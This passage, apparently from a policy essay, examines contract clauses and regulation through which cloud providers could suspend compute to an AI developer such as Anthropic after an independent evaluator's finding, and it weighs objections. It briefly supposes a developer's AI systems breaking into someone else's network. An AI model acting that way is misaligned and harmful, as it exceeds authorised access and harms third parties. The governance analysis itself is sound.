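Partners could also suspend a developer's minimum payments while it pauses work to fix a fault, provided an evaluator has confirmed the pause, and extend the contract by the same period. Anthropic's minimum commitments to the three clouds average about $34 billion a year, or $2.8 billion a month, according to Sean, and it owes them even during such a pause. Anthropic has paused training for a month before, according to Hindustan Times. During a shortage the clouds would lose little, since they could rent out the idle machines.

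#### Suspension after an independent finding

AWS's standard terms let it suspend part of a customer's service if the customer's use puts anyone at risk. A developer's contract could contain a narrower version of this right. For example, if a named evaluator found that the developer's systems had broken into someone else's network, the partner would stop supplying machines for the affected research until the evaluator confirmed that the problem was fixed. The contract would have to state that this suspension was not a breach by the partner, because Anthropic's contracts with all three cloud providers let it cancel after a serious breach that the provider fails to fix.

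The companies would also have to choose whether to give the partner a right or a duty to suspend. If it had only a right, the partner would decide after the incident, when it still has a large stake to protect, and would probably do nothing. A duty would remove that decision, but the two companies could still agree to waive it, as Schelling's argument about enforceable bets implies, so the contract might require the evaluator's consent to a waiver.

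A clause that lets a cloud provider impose a sanction would work well for capacity it has not yet delivered. Providers deliver capacity in blocks, so they could apply the sanction in the small steps Schelling recommended, and no customer relies on a block that has not opened. Anthropic's contract with Microsoft already lets it cancel blocks that Microsoft fails to deliver. A matching clause could let Microsoft withhold the next block while a serious finding remained unresolved.

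Anthropic already accepts automatic penalties elsewhere. Rijo reported that employees lose a special class of voting stock if they go to work for a competitor. The condition is clear, and nobody has to decide whether enforcing it is worthwhile.

#### Cloud companies as intermediaries for a regulator

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* that governments should regulate AI partly through the companies that supply its computing power. These companies would act as securers, protecting models and data centres from theft and attack; as record keepers, giving governments information about large AI projects; as verifiers, checking what customers were doing; and as enforcers, restricting customers who broke the rules.

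The proposal relies largely on information that cloud companies already have. A provider can often tell from billing and technical records whether a customer is training a large model or running an existing one, and how much computing power it has used, without reading the customer's data.

A legal duty would change both L and H. A provider that ignored a regulator's order to suspend a developer would face a penalty, which would add to H. The rule would bind all cloud companies, so customers could not keep using a suspended model by moving to another cloud. The companies would also not need to agree with one another, which would avoid most of the competition problem.

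A cloud provider could notice an unusually large training run in its records, but not a skipped safety test. No single provider would see all of Anthropic's computing, because Anthropic has signed dozens of computing contracts and bought data centre equipment itself. A regulator would have to combine the providers' records and audit the providers, because Amazon, for example, would have a $386 billion financial incentive to overlook a problem at Anthropic.

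The United States has moved away from this approach. Heim and colleagues used President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as their example of how record keeping might begin, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The export order of June 2026 shows that his administration will still act against a model it considers dangerous, but that order went to the developer and set no general rule for cloud companies.

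### Objections to giving partners these powers

The most serious objection is that a partner could use a power meant for safety against a competitor. Anthropic told investors that it competes for computing power with much richer companies, "many of which develop their own competitive AI models", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO: 9 things investors must examine before betting on Claude maker* (2026). An independent finding would remove most of this danger if the partner's own models had to pass the same test. A partner's refusal to accept this condition would be a good reason to doubt its motives.

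A developer could also lose its independence. Anthropic designed its governance to keep control away from investors. The trustees who choose most of its directors are meant to be "financially disinterested", according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026). No cloud company meets that description. A broad right to suspend Anthropic could give Amazon more influence over its decisions than the trustees have. A clause covering only published tests and serious incidents would leave the trustees in charge of everything else.

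Governments could also exploit a partner's power to suspend a developer. When the Pentagon moved against Anthropic in February 2026, the partners kept selling Claude to their other customers. If their contracts had allowed them to suspend Anthropic at will, officials could have pressed them to do so, and the partners would have had one fewer legal reason to refuse. This is a strong argument for requiring a specific technical finding for any suspension and for letting the developer appeal quickly.

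Full exit would also badly hurt customers that have done nothing wrong, such as a hospital that uses Claude. A suspension limited to research would harm them much less, at least in principle, because serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026, according to an estimate by Tom's Hardware.

If Amazon shut down a research cluster, Anthropic could move the research to machines that had been serving customers, because it treats its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads." Anthropic already has more demand than it can meet, so those customers would have to wait. A suspension clause would need to prevent this, perhaps by requiring the developer to keep serving existing customers first. To enforce that requirement, the partner would have to check how the developer used machines on other clouds, including those of the partner's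 competitors, but only a regulator or an outside evaluator could reasonably see those records.
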